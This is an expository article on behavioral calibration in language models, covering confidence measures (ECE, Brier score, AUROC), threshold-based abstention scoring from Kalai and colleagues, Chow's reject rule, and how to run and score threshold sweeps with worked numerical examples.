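# Behavioral calibration of language models: judging confidence by when a model answers and when it abstains

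## Three ways a language model can show how sure it is

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Its answers to factual questions are as fluent when they are wrong as when they are right, so researchers want a usable sign of how likely an answer is to be correct. One such sign is whether the model answers or abstains. A model is behaviorally calibrated if, for any probability of being correct that its instructions require, it answers the questions on which it reaches that probability and abstains on the rest. The term "behavioral calibration" dates from 2025. Most earlier work on confidence studied either the model's internal probabilities or the confidence it states, and the field's vocabulary comes from that work.

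A single question can bring out all of these signals. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, to give Kalai's birthday as day and month, but only if known. In three attempts, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are wrong; the correct date is in autumn.

The model's output distribution gave the first of those dates, "03-07", some probability, say 4%, which is its token-level confidence. If a user had asked for a number, the model might have written, for example, "03-07, 80% sure", which is its reported confidence. The instructions could also have told the model to give a date only if it had at least a 90% chance of being right, and otherwise to write "I don't know". The model's choice between answering and abstaining would then indicate how sure it was without stating a probability. The way a language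 model works doesn't force the token probability, the stated number and this choice to agree.

### Calibration and discrimination

Token-level and reported confidence are both numbers, and the usual test of such a number is calibration. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a system is perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers to which it attaches confidence p, a fraction p is right:

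P(right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Of 100 predictions that a well-calibrated model makes with 0.8 confidence, 80 should be right. Calibration depends on the questions as well as the model, so a model that is well calibrated on trivia may not be on arithmetic.

No finite test holds enough answers at exactly 0.8 to check this directly. Guo and colleagues therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

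ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It gives confidence 0.9 on 50 of them and gets 40 right, and it gives 0.6 on the other 50 and gets 30 right. Accuracy is 0.1 below confidence in the first bin and equal to it in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. For the Brier score, the first bin contributes 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 = 8.5 and the second 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 12, which gives 20.5 ÷ 100 = 0.205. In the table, the 100 answers stay the same and only the confidence attached to them changes.

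| Confidence on the first 50 and the other 50 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.62 |

The last column measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its overall level. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

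The model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. The model in the bottom row gives confidences that are far too low, but it ranks the answers exactly as well as the model in the top row. Anyone with a set of marked answers could correct its confidences by reading 0.2 as 0.8 and 0.1 as 0.6. Relabelling can't make a constant 0.7 separate right answers from wrong ones. For a model that may abstain, discrimination limits how well it can choose which questions to decline, while calibration affects whether it sets its confidence threshold for answering in the right place.

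### Why token probabilities are hard to read

Token probabilities are easiest to interpret when one token is the whole answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability each model assigned to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the model seemed biased against choosing that option.

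Free-form answers have no option letter whose probability can be looked up. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, and the model has to divide its probability between them and every other wording. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) conclude in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that the probability of a string reflects uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, so a model can give each of a claim's many paraphrases a low probability even when it has little doubt about the claim itself. Adding up the probabilities of the paraphrases is sometimes possible, but the list for a complicated claim has no clear end.

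One way around the difficulty is to sample many answers to the same question. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups the answers that mean the same thing and computes uncertainty over the groups. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) drew 50 responses per question, used string matching or a second language model to merge equivalent answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models (those with pretraining only) were nearly always well calibrated by this measure, provided they answered directly in a word or a sentence.

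Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation, which is partly proved and partly conjectured. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to its most likely answer on certain questions, but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from every wording of that answer would lower the pretraining loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. But the model can make this shift only if, before its first word, it has some internal estimate of what its answer will be.

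Reasoning text undermines that condition, because a model that works through a mathematics problem before answering usually cannot predict its final answer at the outset. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration on mathematics was much worse when models reasoned first. On grade-school problems, the base models were underconfident. Their most frequent answer over 50 attempts was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of the attempts produced it. Reading the final answer's token probability does not solve the problem, because that probability is conditional on the reasoning before it. A model that has just derived 42 is very likely to write 42 next, whether or not the derivation is sound.

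### The early history, 2022 to 2023

Kadavath and colleagues tried to extend the good calibration seen on multiple-choice questions to open questions. They had a model propose an answer, showed it that answer with the options "True" and "False", and took the probability of "True" as its confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. With examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right far more often than answers in general. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. These predictions distinguished well between questions the model got right and wrong on trivia, the training domain (AUROC 0.86), but much less well on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage (AUROC 0.61).

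In the same year, Lin and colleagues studied reported confidence by fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow each answer to an addition or subtraction problem with a confidence level, in numbers or in words. The training label was the model's actual success rate on that type of problem. They then tested the model on different kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, the stated numbers had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.374 for the probability of the answer's own tokens (lower is better). On multiplication and division, token probability did better, with 0.104 against 0.155, and the stated numbers did no better than a single constant carried over from training. The results showed that a model can learn to state useful confidence, but they were weaker evidence on whether stated confidence is better than token probability.

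Post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers turn a base model into an assistant, can worsen calibration. It often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate responses and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed, in charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint, that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but not after. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards concentrating probability on the preferred answer, whereas pretraining rewards matching frequencies. Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar miscalibration in their own assistant models and largely removed it by raising a single setting, the temperature, to 2.5, which flattens the whole probability distribution.

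Many developers of assistant models did not disclose token probabilities at all, which made asking for a number attractive. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared stated confidence in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2 with the models' own answer probabilities, which they estimated from the most common answer in ten samples. On trivia questions the ECE of GPT-3.5 fell from 0.140 to 0.068 when it stated a number, and that of GPT-4 from 0.078 to 0.024. On science questions a plain request helped GPT-3.5 little (0.256 to 0.234), but asking for four candidate answers with a probability for each brought the error down to 0.065. (Their ECE, as they describe it, averages squared gaps, so these values do not compare directly with those of Guo and colleagues.)

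The improvement was mostly in the overall level of the models' confidence, which did not become noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues tested this second ability, called discrimination, by measuring how accuracy rises as a system keeps only its more confident answers. Higher scores are better. On trivia, using stated numbers raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.869 to 0.879, but GPT-4's fell from 0.950 to 0.937 and Claude 1's from 0.915 to 0.839.

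### Reported confidence in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not settled whether post-training causes miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one small Mistral model and found clear miscalibration only in the version that had gone through preference training. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base models on all three confidence measures it compared. Both findings may well be right, because "post-training" covers many procedures and "confidence" covers several measurements. When miscalibration appears, it can often be repaired. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) cut the ECE of GPT-4o from about 21% to 7% by using a pretrained model to help adjust its confidence.

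In a 2026 survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues describe overconfidence in stated confidence as well documented, in small models across tasks generally and in large models on hard tasks. But one study they review found underconfidence on a coaching task, and they call the findings on calibration mixed and task-dependent. They rate discrimination as weak to moderate overall, and cite work in which long reasoning traces raised accuracy but made the model's confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right.

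In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, a fairly recent model, on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.172 and a Brier score of 0.218 over all questions. The model's best guesses were wrong slightly more than half the time, so a constant forecast equal to its overall accuracy would have had a Brier score of about 0.25. Its stated confidence therefore carried some information, but not much. Adding announced payoffs and a short list of principles about truthfulness to the prompt lowered the ECE to 0.104 and the Brier score to 0.186. Zong and colleagues could not make the comparison with token probabilities for GPT-5 mini or Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the two models they used through commercial interfaces, because neither supported it.

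Even excellent scores on all these measures don't show whether a model will abstain when it should. Confidence, Zong and colleagues write, "is not itself an abstention policy". Someone has to set the minimum confidence for answering, and either the model or a separate program has to apply it. If a program suppresses every answer below that threshold, the program is deciding when to abstain. A model left to decide for itself may state a calibrated 60% and answer anyway when the rule requires 90%, and its ECE and Brier score would be the same as if it had declined.

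Models vary widely in how often they answer when they are allowed to abstain. When Zong and colleagues told three models to write "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70% of the PopQA questions, GPT-5 mini 29%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 0.2%. The instruction didn't define "uncertain", so none of these rates is simply a mistake. In the birthday example, DeepSeek-V3 was similarly told to give the date only if known, and it gave a different date every time. To judge such choices, an evaluator has to state the required confidence in the question itself and see which questions the model answers.

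## What behavioral calibration asks of a model

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed adding an instruction to each question that states the required confidence. It would begin "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then explain that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The evaluator picks the confidence threshold t, a probability of at least 0 and below 1. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so one wrong answer cancels nine right ones.

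They were reacting to how benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, score abstention. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so "I don't know" always earns nothing, while a guess might earn a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its rating instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing fabricated facts.

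Some exams for people deduct points for mistakes, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, as Kalai and colleagues note. A five-option exam that deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong answer has a confidence threshold of 0.2. A blind guess has the same chance of being right, so it gains nothing on average.

### From the penalty to the threshold

Let q be the correctness probability, meaning the chance that the answer the model would give is right, and let L be the error penalty. Answering earns 1 point with probability q and loses L points with probability 1 − q, so the expected score is q − (1 − q)L. Substituting L = t/(1 − t) gives

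q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = [q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t]/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

The denominator is positive, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when q is above t and a lower one when q is below it. If q equals t, the expected scores are the same, so the rule can read either "more than t" or "at least t". The formula also gives the size of the difference. At t = 0.9, answering a question with q = 0.95 gains half a point on average, and answering one with q = 0.6 loses three points.

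This rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957) applied statistical decision theory to machines that read printed characters and could reject a doubtful character instead of naming it. One of his criteria for a good machine was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rejection rule, under which the machine accepts the most probable category if its probability reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects the item. The paper also described the relation between errors and rejections that follows from this rule.

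The threshold depends on the relative losses from errors and abstentions. Suppose that a right answer has a loss of 0, an abstention has a loss of r and an error has a loss of e. Answering has an expected loss of (1 − q)e, which is less than r when q is above 1 − r/e. In the scoring of Kalai and colleagues, an abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 1 + L points less, so r = 1 and e = 1 + L. The threshold is therefore 1 − 1/(1 + L), or L/(1 + L), which equals t.

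Under Chow's rule, an engineer builds the threshold into a character reader, which compares it with a probability it has computed. In the 2025 proposal, the threshold is stated in the prompt, and the model has to apply it using its own estimate of its accuracy, which may be poor. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses the same rule on a different scale, cautions that the scoring gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that its estimate of its probability of success is accurate. Chow's rule has the same limitation, since it gives the best trade-off only if the probabilities are accurate.

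### The 2025 definition and its wording

When the threshold is stated, one way of behaving is optimal for every threshold, and Kalai and colleagues named it behavioral calibration. In introducing the idea, they mistakenly write that the model should output "I don't know" where its correctness probability is "greater than the target". Their own calculation shows that it should be lower. Some later work uses the same name for models trained to state numerical confidence, which is a different skill.

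Their list of sample thresholds contains a second mistake. It gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds, so a model with a 70% chance of being right would receive contradictory instructions. The penalty would favour answering, but the stated threshold would require the model to abstain.

Neither slip affects the argument, and the later version corrects both. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) pairs t = 0.75 with a penalty of 3 and has the model abstain below the threshold. Vempala, one of the four authors, had also stated the rule the right way round in a December 2025 talk on the work.

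The 2025 definition covers more than the choice between answering and abstaining. Kalai and colleagues write that a behaviorally calibrated model "must formulate the most useful response in which it is at least t confident". Suppose a model asked for Kalai's birthday has a 30% chance of getting the date right, 60% for the month and 95% for the season. It should name the month at t = 0.5, say "sometime in autumn" at t = 0.9, and say "I don't know" at t = 0.99. Abstention is then the vaguest possible answer, which cannot be wrong because it commits to nothing.

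The broad wording also covers longer texts. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they add that degrees of error would be more natural. If a model has a 95% chance of being right about each claim, and the claims are independent, a biography of 20 claims has a 36% chance of containing no falsehoods, and one of five claims has a 77% chance. At a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the model should write five claims and leave out the rest.

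But the proposed scoring can't reward such responses properly, because it gives 1 point for a right answer however precise the answer is. If graders accepted any true statement, a model would score best by giving answers that are certain to be true, such as "on some day of the year". If they accepted only the full date, "sometime in autumn" would count as a mistake or an abstention. Identifying the "most useful" response requires ranking responses by usefulness, and neither the threshold nor the penalty provides a ranking. Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. The scoring does fit short questions with a single reference answer well, because the definition then only requires a model to choose between answering and abstaining.

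On both the broad and the narrow reading, the evaluator only needs to judge whether the response the model gave is right. This avoids a problem with token probabilities, which are hard to interpret because the same claim can be worded in many ways.

### Rewarding abstention instead of penalizing errors

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if its text makes clear how errors and abstentions are scored. They also change the scale so that a mistake scores 0 and an abstention scores t, while a right answer still scores 1. They find this scale easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, for example, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces the instruction they used, which begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is <", followed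 by the threshold as a percentage and then the credit for abstaining.

The two scales always rank the options in the same order. Multiplying every penalty-based score by 1 − t and then adding t gives the reward-based score, and neither step changes the order. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses another version, in which abstaining scores 0, a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong answer scores −t.

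| Scoring | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Average gain from answering rather than abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty (2025) | 1 | −t/(1 − t) | 0 | (q − t)/(1 − t) |
| Abstention reward (2026) | 1 | 0 | t | q − t |
| Balanced stakes | 1 − t | −t | 0 | q − t |

This equivalence holds for a test-taker that maximizes its expected score, but a language model might respond differently to the two descriptions. Kalai and colleagues ran a small check with the error-penalty wording and found similar performance.

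The scales do differ in how results look. At high thresholds, cautious models all score close together near the top of the abstention-reward scale, since even a model that never answers earns t on every question. On the penalty scale, a perfect score is still 1, and a reckless model can score far below zero. Moon therefore gives results on both scales where the choice of scale affects how they are interpreted.

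In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues also call the desired behavior "controllable abstention", which a model demonstrates by performing well across penalties. This standard is looser than the 2025 definition because "well" is inexact, whereas behavioral calibration specifies the correct choice for each question at each threshold.

### One policy for every threshold

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. Its answer has a 95% chance of being right on 50 of them, a 60% chance on 30, and a 20% chance on the other 20. If it answers everything, it will on average get 47.5 + 18 + 4 = 69.5 questions right and 30.5 wrong.

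At t = 0.75, each mistake subtracts 3 points. Answering the 50 strong questions yields an expected 47.5 − 3 × 2.5 = 40 points. Answering the 30 middling questions, with 18 right answers and 12 mistakes, would lower the total by 18 points, and answering the 20 weak ones would lower it by another 44. An ideal model therefore answers only the 50 strong questions. The table gives the expected totals for this policy and three others on the error-penalty scale.

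| Policy | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if q is above the stated t | 69.5 | 51 | 40 | 25 |
| Always answer | 69.5 | 39 | −22 | −205 |
| Always use a cutoff of 0.5 | 65.5 | 51 | 22 | −65 |
| Always use a cutoff of 0.75 | 47.5 | 45 | 40 | 25 |

A model that isn't told the threshold has to answer the same set of questions at every threshold. Any such fixed policy matches the ideal at some threshold, but none does at all of them. If the model answers everything, it does best when mistakes carry no penalty and very badly when they lose 9 points. If it answers only the strong questions, it misses out on 22 points when there is no penalty. Once the threshold is in the prompt, the model can answer a different set each time, so it no longer has to trade performance at one threshold for performance at another. The differences at t = 0.9 look smaller on the abstention-reward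 scale, where the ideal model earns 92.5 points, one that never answers earns 90, and one that always answers earns 69.5.

Results from two OpenAI models illustrate the conflict. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, without saying how answers would be scored. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but any penalty above about 0.08 points per mistake puts GPT-5-mini ahead. When the instructions told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead in accuracy had come from guessing more often.

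Kalai and colleagues say only that a single model "may be" best across all thresholds, and the caution is justified because models also differ in what they know. A model that is certain to be right on 60 questions and certain to be wrong on the other 40 earns 60 points at every threshold if it abstains on those 40 whenever mistakes are penalized. It scores lower than the ideal policy in the table at t = 0 (60 against 69.5) and higher at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, yet both models are behaviorally calibrated. A model with no chance of answering anything correctly is also behaviorally calibrated if it abstains at every threshold above zero. Behavioral calibration depends only on the choices a model makes given its chances of being right, while a total score also reflects how much the model knows.

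Another objection to stating the threshold is that, in practice, people rarely tell a chatbot how sure they want it to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The harm an error does also depends on the request. An invented expansion of an acronym usually does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator. A model could follow stated thresholds perfectly and still choose badly when it has to judge the stakes itself.

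Even so, stating the threshold is useful because it makes grading objective. Developers who disagree about how heavily to penalize a hallucination can still agree on whether a model followed the rule it was given. Kalai and colleagues argue that the thresholds in such a test can even be arbitrary or random. This is a convincing defence of stating thresholds in tests, but it leaves open how a model should behave when no threshold is stated.

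### Three requirements of rising strength

"Adjusts its abstention to the threshold" can mean several things, some stricter than others. The weakest requirement is that coverage, the share of questions the model answers, must not rise when the threshold t rises. Coverage can stay the same, as it does for the ideal model in the example, which answers the same 50 questions at 0.75 and at 0.9.

A stricter form of this requirement applies to individual questions. Moon points out that if a model's estimate of its chances of answering correctly doesn't depend on the threshold, the model should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. A model could break this rule on many questions while its overall coverage fell smoothly as the threshold rose, because it could newly decline more questions than it newly answered. Moon treats both checks as necessary but not sufficient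 for following the threshold.

They are not sufficient because a model can decline the wrong questions. Suppose a model facing the 100 questions declines at random, answering all of them at t = 0, half at 0.5, a quarter at 0.75 and a tenth at 0.9. Its coverage falls as an evaluator would hope, but its answers are right 69.5% of the time at every threshold. Its expected loss is 5.5 points at 0.75 and 20.5 at 0.9, so at those thresholds it would do better to decline every question.

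A stronger requirement is that selective accuracy, the share of answered questions that are right, should be at least t. This has a direct meaning in points. On the abstention-reward scale, as Moon shows, a model's average gain over abstaining on everything is

coverage × (selective accuracy − t).

A model that answers at least one question therefore scores higher than one that always abstains if and only if its selective accuracy is above t. A negative total on the error-penalty scale means that the model's selective accuracy was below t. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 mostly abstained more as t rose, but all four scored below zero at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9.

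Accuracy above the threshold doesn't guarantee that the model responds to the threshold. A model that answered only the 50 strong questions in the example, whatever the instructions, would be right 95% of the time and would exceed every threshold in the table. But it would score lower than it could at t = 0 and t = 0.5. An evaluator therefore needs to check coverage as well as accuracy.

Behavioral calibration requires the right choice on each question, so a model can fail at it even if its coverage falls as the threshold rises and its accuracy stays above the threshold. For example, suppose a model is too slow to start abstaining as the threshold t rises. It answers all 100 questions at t = 0 and t = 0.5, the strong and middling ones at 0.75, and only the strong ones at 0.9. Its coverage never rises, and its selective accuracy is always above the threshold, at 69.5%, 69.5%, 81.9% and 95%.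 But its expected scores are 69.5, 39, 22 and 25, compared with 69.5, 51, 40 and 25 for the ideal model.

The loss at 0.75 comes from the 30 middling questions. Each has only a 60% chance of a right answer, so the model should decline all of them, but the mistake doesn't show in the average because the 50 strong questions raise it to 81.9%. The accuracy test can fail to detect too much caution just as easily. A model that answered only ten of the strong questions at 0.75 would have a selective accuracy of 95% but earn 8 of a possible 40 points.

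The requirement on each question is hard to check directly because no one can observe q for a single question. Each answer is either right or wrong, and probabilities can be observed only over many questions or attempts. It is also somewhat ambiguous whose probability matters. Kalai and colleagues treat the model's confidence and its probability of being correct as the same, which is true only if the model's estimates are accurate. Moon calls a model "threshold-compliant" if it answers exactly when the probability it assigns to being correct exceeds t. Behavioral calibration requires more, because it compares t with the actual chance of being right.

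An overconfident model can be compliant without being behaviorally calibrated. Suppose it estimates that it has an 80% chance of answering each of the 30 middling questions correctly, when the true chance is 60%. At t = 0.75 it will answer them, as the instructions require given its estimate, and lose 18 points. A model that correctly estimated 60% but used a cutoff of 0.5 instead of the stated threshold would answer the same 80 questions and get the same score.

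## Measuring it with a sweep of stated thresholds

A threshold sweep tests whether a model's choices to answer or decline change with the stated threshold, since an evaluator cannot see the cutoff the model uses. The evaluator asks the model the same questions several times, changing the threshold in the instructions each time, and records which questions the model gets right, gets wrong and declines.

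### Running a sweep

The evaluator first chooses a set of questions and uses the same set at every threshold. Otherwise, a drop in coverage might only mean that one batch was harder than another. Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA, which Wei, Karina and colleagues introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). That paper describes an ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as it can and doesn't attempt those on which it isn't confident. It doesn't specify how confident the model has to be, so a sweep adds a stated confidence threshold.

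The choice of questions affects the result. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, each question needed a single indisputable answer that doesn't change over time, and most questions had to draw a false answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. Selecting questions because a model got them wrong will make that model look overconfident on them even if it is behaviorally calibrated, because the selection removes many of its correct answers. This bias should be strongest for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, but it may extend to later models that make similar mistakes.

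The next step is to choose the thresholds and write each one into the prompt. Kalai and colleagues used 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) used 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and one test used steps of 0.01 up to 0.95. Its prompt tells the model to give a final answer only if its confidence is at least the threshold, and otherwise to write "I am not sure". Unlike an open rubric, this prompt doesn't mention points. A threshold of 0 needs its own wording, because the model can't gain anything by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues tell the model to make its best guess, which also shows how it would do on questions it declines at higher thresholds.

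The evaluator should ask each question in a fresh conversation at each threshold. Otherwise the model's earlier response would be in its input and could influence the next one, so the evaluator couldn't attribute a change to the threshold. It also helps to ask every question once without any rule. Scoring those responses under every penalty shows how the model would do if its behavior didn't depend on the stakes.

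The evaluator then sorts the responses into right, wrong and abstained, usually with a second language model as grader. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reprints SimpleQA's grading instructions, which count a response as correct if it names Barack Obama's daughters correctly but adds that the writer isn't sure and would have to double-check. A hedged response is therefore still graded as an answer, and it loses as many points as a confident one if it is wrong. In contrast, He and colleagues search for the exact phrase that their prompt prescribes for abstaining, so a model that declines in other words would probably be counted as wrong.

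Because models sample their output, the same prompt can produce an answer on one attempt and an abstention on the next. Kalai and colleagues took two responses per question at each threshold. The fine-grained sweep by He and colleagues used 1,024 per question, on 60 problems from two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Repeats reduce the noise from sampling, but they don't add questions, so the 61,440 responses at each threshold still describe the model's behavior on only 60 problems.

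Finally, the evaluator plots coverage, which should never rise, and selective accuracy, which should never be below t, against the threshold.

### Measures computed from the choices

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce these curves to one number. Average overconfidence, which He and colleagues use, is the mean shortfall of selective accuracy below the threshold:

average overconfidence = average over all tested t of max(0, t − selective accuracy at t).

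A model that gets 70% of its answers right at t = 0.9 has a shortfall of 0.2 there, and one that gets 95% right has none. Like selective accuracy, the measure can't detect needless abstention or, on easy questions, a model that ignores the threshold. He et al. report an average overconfidence of 0 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, for a model rewarded in training only for correct answers. That model gets 93% of the problems right when required to answer them all, so its accuracy can exceed every tested threshold without any abstention.

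Selective accuracy is undefined when a model answers nothing, and He and colleagues set it to 0 in that case. This prevents a model from getting a perfect result by never answering, but it also penalizes a model that is right to decline everything. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being correct on every question, and the thresholds run from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. If it always answers, its average overconfidence is 0.405. If it always abstains, its average overconfidence rises to 0.45, even though abstaining is the correct choice at every threshold except 0.

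He et al. therefore also report the mean of (correct − t) over all questions, counting abstentions as 0. This is the average score on the balanced-stakes scale described earlier. It penalizes both kinds of bad choice in proportion to the distance between q and t, so bad choices have little effect when q is close to t.

Like any total score, it also reflects what the model knows, and a short calculation separates the two influences. Suppose a model answers a question at every threshold up to some cutoff c and declines it at every higher one. Let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaging the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

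∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2 = ½ [y − (y − c)²].

The last step uses y² = y. He et al. derive this for a program that compares a stated confidence c with each threshold, but it also holds for a model that makes the choices itself. Averaged over many questions, the score is half the model's accuracy minus half the Brier score of its cutoffs. A low score can therefore come from low accuracy, badly placed cutoffs, or both.

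Wu and colleagues use a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR(t), which is the share of all questions that the model gets right at threshold t divided by the share it gets wrong. Their signal-to-noise gain compares the whole sweep with the performance at t = 0:

gain = log [(average share right over all t ÷ average share wrong over all t) ÷ SNR(0)].

The gain is positive if abstention removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The gain doesn't measure whether the model abstained on too many questions it would have answered correctly.

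The table applies the three measures to the earlier example of 100 questions, in which q is 0.95 for 50 questions, 0.6 for 30 and 0.2 for 20. The thresholds are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All values are expected values, and the gain uses natural logarithms. Every policy answers all 100 questions at t = 0. The policy that abstains too late also answers all of them at 0.5, then the 80 with the highest q at 0.75 and the 50 with the highest q at 0.9.

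| Policy | Average overconfidence | Mean score | Signal-to-noise gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if q is above t | 0 | 0.269 | 0.70 |
| Abstain too late | 0 | 0.243 | 0.35 |
| Above t = 0, answer only the 50 strong questions | 0 | 0.261 | 0.90 |
| Always answer | 0.065 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Above t = 0, answer nothing | 0.538 | 0.174 | 0 |

Average overconfidence doesn't distinguish the first three policies. The signal-to-noise gain ranks the overcautious third policy above the ideal one, because it eliminates most of the errors and losing some right answers has little effect on the ratio. Only the mean score ranks the ideal policy first. The ideal policy's lead over the overcautious one is small, since answering a question with q = 0.6 adds only 0.1 points at t = 0.5.

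Published values of the signal-to-noise gain also need care. Wu and colleagues report 0.207 for GPT-5 on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. They asked the model for an answer and a confidence and treated it as abstaining whenever that number was below t. The figure therefore describes GPT-5's reported confidence, and a sweep with the threshold in the prompt might give a different one. (Policy consistency and regret, two other measures, also require a reported number.)

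A risk-coverage curve keeps more of the detail by plotting the error rate among answered questions against coverage, with one point for each threshold. A lower curve means fewer errors for the same number of answers. But neither axis shows t, so if a model answered at t = 0.9 the questions it should answer at 0.5, and at 0.5 those it should answer at 0.2, its points would still lie on the ideal model's curve. The curve shows how well the model chooses which questions to decline first, but not whether it declines them at the right threshold.

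### How an average hides bad choices

The policy that abstains too late keeps its selective accuracy above the threshold by mixing questions it is very likely to get right with middling ones. An average can also hide much worse choices. Suppose that at t = 0.75 a model answers 80 questions with q = 0.95 and 20 with q = 0.3. On average it gets 76 + 6 = 82 of the 100 right, which is above the threshold, but answering the last 20 lowers its expected total on the error-penalty scale from 64 points to 28.

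How many bad answers can hide this way depends on how easy the other questions are. If the good answers are right with probability a and the bad ones with probability b, selective accuracy stays at or above t as long as the bad ones make up no more than

(a − t)/(a − b)

of all answers. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.3, this is 31% at t = 0.75 and 8% at t = 0.9. An evaluator can therefore make a model look better by adding easy questions to the test.

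The same thing happens when researchers pool several benchmarks. He et al. report that the larger of their two trained models has an average overconfidence of 0.001 over all examples from eight benchmarks, but 0.368 on one of them, SimpleQA-Verified. The model got only 8.3% of those questions right when it had to answer, but its good results on easier benchmarks offset this in the pooled figure.

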